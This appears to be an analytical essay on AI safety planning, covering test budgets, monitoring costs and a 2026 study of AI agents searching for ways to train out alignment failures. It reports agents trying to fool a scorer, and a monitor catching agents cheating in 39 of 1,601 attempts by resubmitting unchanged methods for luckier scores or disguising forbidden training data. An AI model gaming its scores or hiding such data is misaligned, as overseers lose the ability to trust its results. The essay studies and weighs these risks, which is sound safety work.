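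Broad tests are better than narrow ones at finding surprises. A test of whether an agent tries to steal answer keys would have missed most of what happened in July, since the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer. Researchers could reasonably use narrow tests for the assumptions marked in the plan and reserve a fixed share of the budget for open-ended runs that people or other models read for anything strange. Otherwise, they will tend to spend all the available time on narrow tests.

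Preparing for a jump that doesn't come wastes less work than it seems to if the steady trend will soon require the same preparation. In another hypothetical case, a new test takes four researcher-months to build, and having it ready would save ten researcher-months if a jump came within six months. At a 30% chance of a jump, the expected saving is three researcher-months, which is less than the four needed to build the test. But if the steady trend means the team will have to build the test within a year anyway, starting early wastes only the work that goes out of date, perhaps one researcher-month, so the expected saving justifies it.

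Other precautions use resources every month. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and says its security changes caused great cost and delays to frontier research. As of 18 August, many of its research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, although it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Measures like these need a stronger justification than a test suite does, and a set date for reviewing whether they are still necessary. After the July attack, the case for isolating agents that can hack was strong even without a further jump in capabilities.

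### Using stronger models for safety research

More capable models could also speed up safety research, which would shorten the testing time in the margin calculation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) examined whether AI agents could find ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. Two of the three authors work with Anthropic, one through its fellows programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

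The experiments covered ten well-studied failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

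A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't get a good overall score by fixing only the easiest benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero.

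The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which is another reason for testers not to rely on a single measure.

The comparison with people is less convincing. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents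 search for methods and people then refine the best ones. Having agents do the searching is also cheaper, since an agent used about $4 of computing an hour and the researchers paid people $150.

A monitor found the agents cheating here too, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, but sometimes it tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The researchers warn that their agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, so a model that did could be much harder to catch.

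A second experiment more closely resembles aligning the next model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

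The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of less than two months of progress at the usual rate. GPT-6 Astra scored about six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that relied on its current model to align the next one might therefore face a gap three times as large, and nobody has shown that the method works across a gap of that size.

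All of this depends on having a benchmark to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research are hard to check. A developer has to decide what a good score on an honesty test implies about a model with real power, and how to combine many imperfect results into one estimate of risk. People often judge such questions wrongly. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

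Combining results is especially risky because the results may share errors. Suppose agents produce five studies that each have a 10% chance of wrongly calling a model safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five rely on one honesty test that has a 5% chance of being misleading, that chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are more likely to share mistakes than a varied group of people. An overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

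Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by choosing failures that researchers already know how to measure. They acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and propose training a model to predict them from a developer's training methods and the failures of earlier versions. They also expect failures that appear only after days of work to be slow to study. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

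For the next six months, safety teams can reasonably have agents search for fixes to known failures, provided the teams keep a test the agents never see and check the runs for cheating. People's time is better spent deciding what to measure and looking for failures that have no benchmark yet. If agents cut the six weeks of testing in the earlier example to two, the company gains about a month of margin, but only if someone has already chosen the right thing to test.
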